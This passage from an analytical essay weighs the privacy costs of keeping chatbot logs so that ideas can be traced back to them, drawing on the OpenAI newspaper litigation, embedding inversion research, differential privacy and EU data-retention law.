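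That reasoning applies better to the resident, who typed her own question, than to the people she might mention. If she had asked the chatbot how to comfort a friend who was getting divorced, the friend wouldn't have volunteered any information.

Tracing also couldn't rely on a small sample to protect privacy. Lee says the 20 million logs are 0.5% of OpenAI's total, which would make the total 4 billion, but he also writes of tens of billions, as do the News Plaintiffs in their filing. The share would be 0.1% of 20 billion logs or 0.05% of 40 billion, so the 0.5% is probably a mistake. At 0.05%, a particular conversation has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being in the sample. That protects the resident fairly well, but only because anyone searching the sample for her conversation would almost certainly not find it.

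Once the sample existed, plaintiffs in a related class action wanted it too. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) notes that Wang had ordered the company to give them the same logs. In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that she had ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles.

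### Did OpenAI hide what it could search?

In the July 2026 filing, the News Plaintiffs ask the court to punish OpenAI for how it handled this evidence. They allege that OpenAI told the court it had no tool to search the logs for particular content, although it had already built one. They also say that by June 2023 it had collected 78 million conversations and had tools to remove personal details from them. They allege that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of logs so that nobody could search them, and deleted billions more. They say it kept deleting logs after the May order, and that more than a million conversations chosen for the sample disappeared before OpenAI could produce them.

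OpenAI denies the allegations. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that they were "blatantly false" and part of an effort to invade people's privacy (*OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). On 14 August, the company told the court that it had neither broken the preservation order nor misrepresented its ability to search (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). It argues that the motion rests on routine practices in heavily contested cases (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). By September, the two sides were also arguing before Stein about whether training on the articles was fair use (Arab News, *OpenAI, Microsoft executives’ quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*).

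According to the filing, the billions of deleted logs that the newspapers call destroyed evidence included chats that users had deleted themselves or had chosen not to save. A court could hardly preserve those chats and also respect the users' wishes. The case also shows how much outsiders depend on the provider to tell them what records it has and can search. A newspaper asking about one letter would have far less power to check the provider's answer than a group of publishers backed by a court.

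### Nineteen billion redactions

One compromise is to keep the conversations but remove the names. OpenAI used an AI tool to do this to the 20 million logs, and the papers say it made more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January 2026. The papers say this version still hides some of their names and web addresses, which makes it harder to search for their articles.

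An archive for tracing would have the same problem, because thorough redaction removes much of the rare detail that makes a match meaningful. A redaction tool might black out the name of the town, the figure of 2.7 and perhaps the council's plan, but leave the mention of pigeons.

Lighter redaction leaves people easier to recognize. In 2006, AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with numbers in place of their names. Reporters from *The New York Times* soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, partly because she had searched for landscapers in her small town in Georgia and for several people named Arnold. A chat can contain much more than a search. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues found that language models could guess attributes such as location and income from people's Reddit comments with up to 85% accuracy, so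 software can now do this kind of detective work.

The opinion piece *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* dismisses two safeguards, the protective order and the removal of names, as "nonsense". That criticism is too strong for a lawsuit, where a lawyer who tried to identify users would risk punishment by the court. It seems more accurate for an archive that many investigators could search for years.

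### Who else would ask for the records?

People who want chat records for other reasons can already get some of them. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that *The Washington Post* found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. The total is probably higher, because much of the evidence in lawsuits and investigations never becomes public. In one case, lawyers for social media companies obtained the ChatGPT history of a teenager who had sued the companies over his mental health. It included a question about what his father meant by a remark about the settlement money.

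In a Florida case, OpenAI itself contacted the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm his ex-girlfriend. He had also been sending her anonymous messages, and he later pleaded guilty. Most people would probably want a company to report that.

OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier but still a tiny share of its users. Police usually start with a suspect and request that person's chats. Tracing starts with a text, so finding the chat it came from means searching the conversations of people nobody suspects.

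Police have also tried to identify a user from prompts. *Forbes* reported in October 2025 that a suspect had told an undercover US agent about some of his ChatGPT prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting Q from *Star Trek*. Investigators then used a warrant to request details from OpenAI about whoever had typed them. The agent had the prompts themselves, so this doesn't show that anyone can find an account from a human retelling.

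Employees and contractors may see the records too. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy because people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. Even if the allegations are false, log matching would require more human review, since somebody has to check whether a stored answer resembles the letter.

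### Getting the text back from an embedding

A provider might hope to avoid these privacy problems by deleting the conversations and keeping only their embeddings. Each embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that looks meaningless to a human reader but is enough for a similarity search.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) that embeddings hide little of the text they encode. Their program guesses the text, encodes the guess and compares the result with the original embedding. It then corrects the wording and tries again. With one encoder, it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, and it could recover full names from embeddings of medical notes.

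Longer passages were much harder to recover exactly, so storing one embedding for the whole 200-token answer would be safer. But storing an embedding for each sentence is better for tracing retold ideas, and most sentences are about the length at which this attack works best.

The attacker also has to be able to run the encoder. A provider could keep the encoder secret, but that helps less than it used to. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues translated embeddings from an unknown encoder into those of a known one, well enough to infer sensitive information about the underlying texts. Adding a little random noise to each embedding is a more promising defence. Morris and colleagues found that a suitable amount made the text much harder to recover and hardly affected ordinary searches. The noise could still prevent a match with a three-sentence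 retelling, which already differs from the original.

### What a yes gives away

Krishna and colleagues suggested telling searchers only whether a text matches a record, but even this can reveal what someone asked. Suppose the owner of a dental practice with six employees submits the sentence "You can report your employer in Mill Street for billing for fillings that nobody had", and the answer is yes. Somebody has probably asked a chatbot about him, and he has six suspects. If he then tries versions that mention a receptionist, a nurse or a trainee, the answers might tell him which one it was.

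Limiting the search to one town and two weeks does the most to prevent false matches, but it also makes a yes more revealing because fewer people could be behind it. Similarity scores would help someone prying into the records even more than a yes or no, since he could keep changing the sentence in whatever direction raised the score.

The provider could limit the number of searches and refuse ones that look like fishing. It could also blur its answers, but there is a mathematical limit to how much that can help. Differential privacy, the standard way of measuring this kind of leak, requires that adding or removing one person's data should make little difference to the result. For the resident's conversation, this means

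$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{it is in the log}) \leq e^{\varepsilon} \times P(\text{yes} \mid \text{it is not in the log})$$

and the same for "no". A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. But dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio, the same quantity that makes a match useful as evidence. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a yes can be at most 2.7 times as likely if her conversation is in the log, which is weaker evidence than the common claim about traffic was in the earlier example. A ratio of 400, like that of the bird table, needs an $\varepsilon$ of about 6. A search that can pick out her conversation therefore can't also hide it.

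Totals don't have this problem. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of a million car-park answers mention homes, and each user contributed one answer. The provider can add random noise that typically changes the count by about one. With $\varepsilon = 1$, that noise is enough to protect each user, and it makes no practical difference to a count of 10,000.

### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organization keep data that identifies people only for as long as it needs the data for a specific purpose. The possibility that someone may later want to trace an idea probably isn't specific enough. The rules are looser for scientific research and for archives in the public interest, with safeguards. A study of how arguments spread might qualify, but a newspaper checking up on one letter-writer would need another justification.

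People can also demand that a provider erase their data, for example when the provider no longer needs it or when they withdraw their consent to its use. The provider can keep data it needs for legal claims, or for research that erasure would seriously impair. The friend could also ask for her data if the resident had described her to the chatbot, but she would first have to know that the resident had done so.

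An archive may still fall under these rules after the names are removed. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes may be personal for someone who can reverse the codes but not for a recipient who can't. A provider that can link a conversation to an account therefore still holds personal data. An outside archive without that link might not, unless the conversations reveal who wrote them, as Thelma Arnold's searches did.

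The closest precedents for a law requiring AI providers to keep all their records concern phone and internet companies. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an EU law that required these companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it ruled that member states couldn't require general and indiscriminate retention of such records to fight crime. It later allowed some exceptions, such as temporary retention in response to a serious threat to national security.

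Those laws didn't cover the content of calls and messages, but the court still objected because the records together could allow very precise conclusions about people's private lives. An archive of conversations would reveal more, and tracing ideas is much less urgent than fighting serious crime.

The comparison is limited because the rulings concern what states may require of companies that carry messages between other people, while a chatbot provider produces half of the conversation itself and may have its own reasons to keep it. Since the EU's Code of Practice leaves logging optional, the GDPR constrains it more directly than the rulings do. In a 2024 case brought by the group La Quadrature du Net, the court also accepted general retention of internet addresses to identify people who infringe copyright online, if strict separation from other data prevents precise conclusions about their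 lives. It would be hard for an archive of conversations to meet that condition, because the conversations themselves reveal people's lives.

### What would be lost without the records

Deleting all records immediately would destroy useful evidence. OpenAI's investigators linked a campaign against a Japanese politician to a ChatGPT user because they could read what he had typed. A log can also clear someone who wrote her own letter and used a chatbot only to correct the spelling.

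Controlling the logs also gives a provider power over what others can learn. If it deletes them after a month, nobody else can find out what its chatbot told people about an election. Researchers can ask the current chatbot the same questions, but by then the company may have withdrawn the version that voters used. In the newspapers' lawsuit, the company that keeps the records also has the most to lose from them.

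These are good reasons to keep some records. Investigators can preserve the accounts they suspect, courts can order evidence preserved in a particular dispute, and researchers can work with a random sample of conversations or with totals. None of these cases covers the resident's conversation, and keeping it for years would help only if someone happened to ask where the idea about the pigeons came from.

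### Ways of keeping less

Engineers have proposed or built tools that could reduce what a provider stores or what a searcher learns. Nobody seems to have tested any of them on retold ideas, so the middle column of this table is a judgement.

| Design | What it could still do for the car-park letter | What it still exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fingerprints only | Nothing, since it finds only exact copies | Texts short enough to guess |
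| Fingerprints that tolerate rewording | Suggest a possible match, with no text to check | Roughly what each conversation was about |
| Full logs for 30 days | Find the answer if the letter appears quickly | Everything, but for a month |
| Encrypted matching | As much as the log behind it | The log itself, and whatever a match reveals |
| Receipts that users keep | Prove what the chatbot told the resident, if she agrees | Only what she chooses to show |
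| Independent custody | As much as a full log | Everything, if the custodian fails or a court orders it |

An exact fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program computes from a text. Nobody can turn the string back into the text, but changing one comma produces a completely different string, so a hash can't match any paraphrase to the original.

A more tolerant fingerprint borrows SemStamp's random directions and stores one bit for each. If the angle between two embeddings is $\theta$, in radians, the chance that they get the same bit is

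$$1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

At the average similarities that Krishna and colleagues measured, the 64-bit fingerprints of two human translations of the same paragraph would share about 50 bits, and those of two random paragraphs about 34. Fingerprints would then match for many human paraphrases, though these were translations of whole paragraphs, not retellings. But anyone with access to the fingerprints and the program could also compute one for "I think I'm pregnant" and look for near matches. Fingerprints that still match after rewording have to be similar for texts with similar meanings, so they reveal meaning.

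A short log's usefulness for tracing depends on how fast ideas travel. As an invented example, suppose half of the retold arguments that reach a newspaper do so within three months, half of the rest in the next three months, and so on. A 30-day log would still hold the source of about 21% of them when they appeared, and an 18-month log about 98%. The first retelling could easily happen the next day, but if later retellings are slow, a short log will no longer hold the source by the time the argument is published.

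With encrypted matching, the searcher encrypts the letter's embedding before sending it, and the provider compares it with the stored embeddings without being able to read it. This is practical on a fairly large scale. *Private Web Search with Tiptoe* (Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues, 2023) describes a search of 360 million web pages that took 2.7 seconds and hid the query from the servers. Encrypted matching would protect a journalist who doesn't want OpenAI to know what she is investigating, but not the resident, whose conversation is still in the log.

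Receipts would give the resident control. The provider would add a digital signature and a date to its answer, give her the file and delete its own copy. She could later prove that the chatbot had come up with the pigeons, or show that her own draft was older. This would suit authors who want credit and people who want to defend themselves. It would be useless against anyone running a propaganda campaign, who would throw the receipts away. It also wouldn't help an investigator who has only the letter, because the provider would have no copy to search.

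Independent custody, in which a body separate from the provider holds the encrypted archive, would keep the most evidence. The key could be split so that, for example, the custodian and a judge both had to approve a search. The custodian could record every search and publish how many it had allowed. The custodian would still be an attractive target for hackers and would have to obey court orders.

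OpenAI's case suggests how controlled access can work when the company under investigation runs it. To inspect its training data, the newspapers' lawyers and experts had to travel to San Francisco and use laptops OpenAI supplied. They complained that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and that its engineers erased their programs and search results from one machine. A neutral custodian would have less reason to obstruct a search, but it would also have to decide which searches justify opening the archive. It would probably turn away the newspaper in the parking example, since neither woman did anything wrong by repeating the argument.
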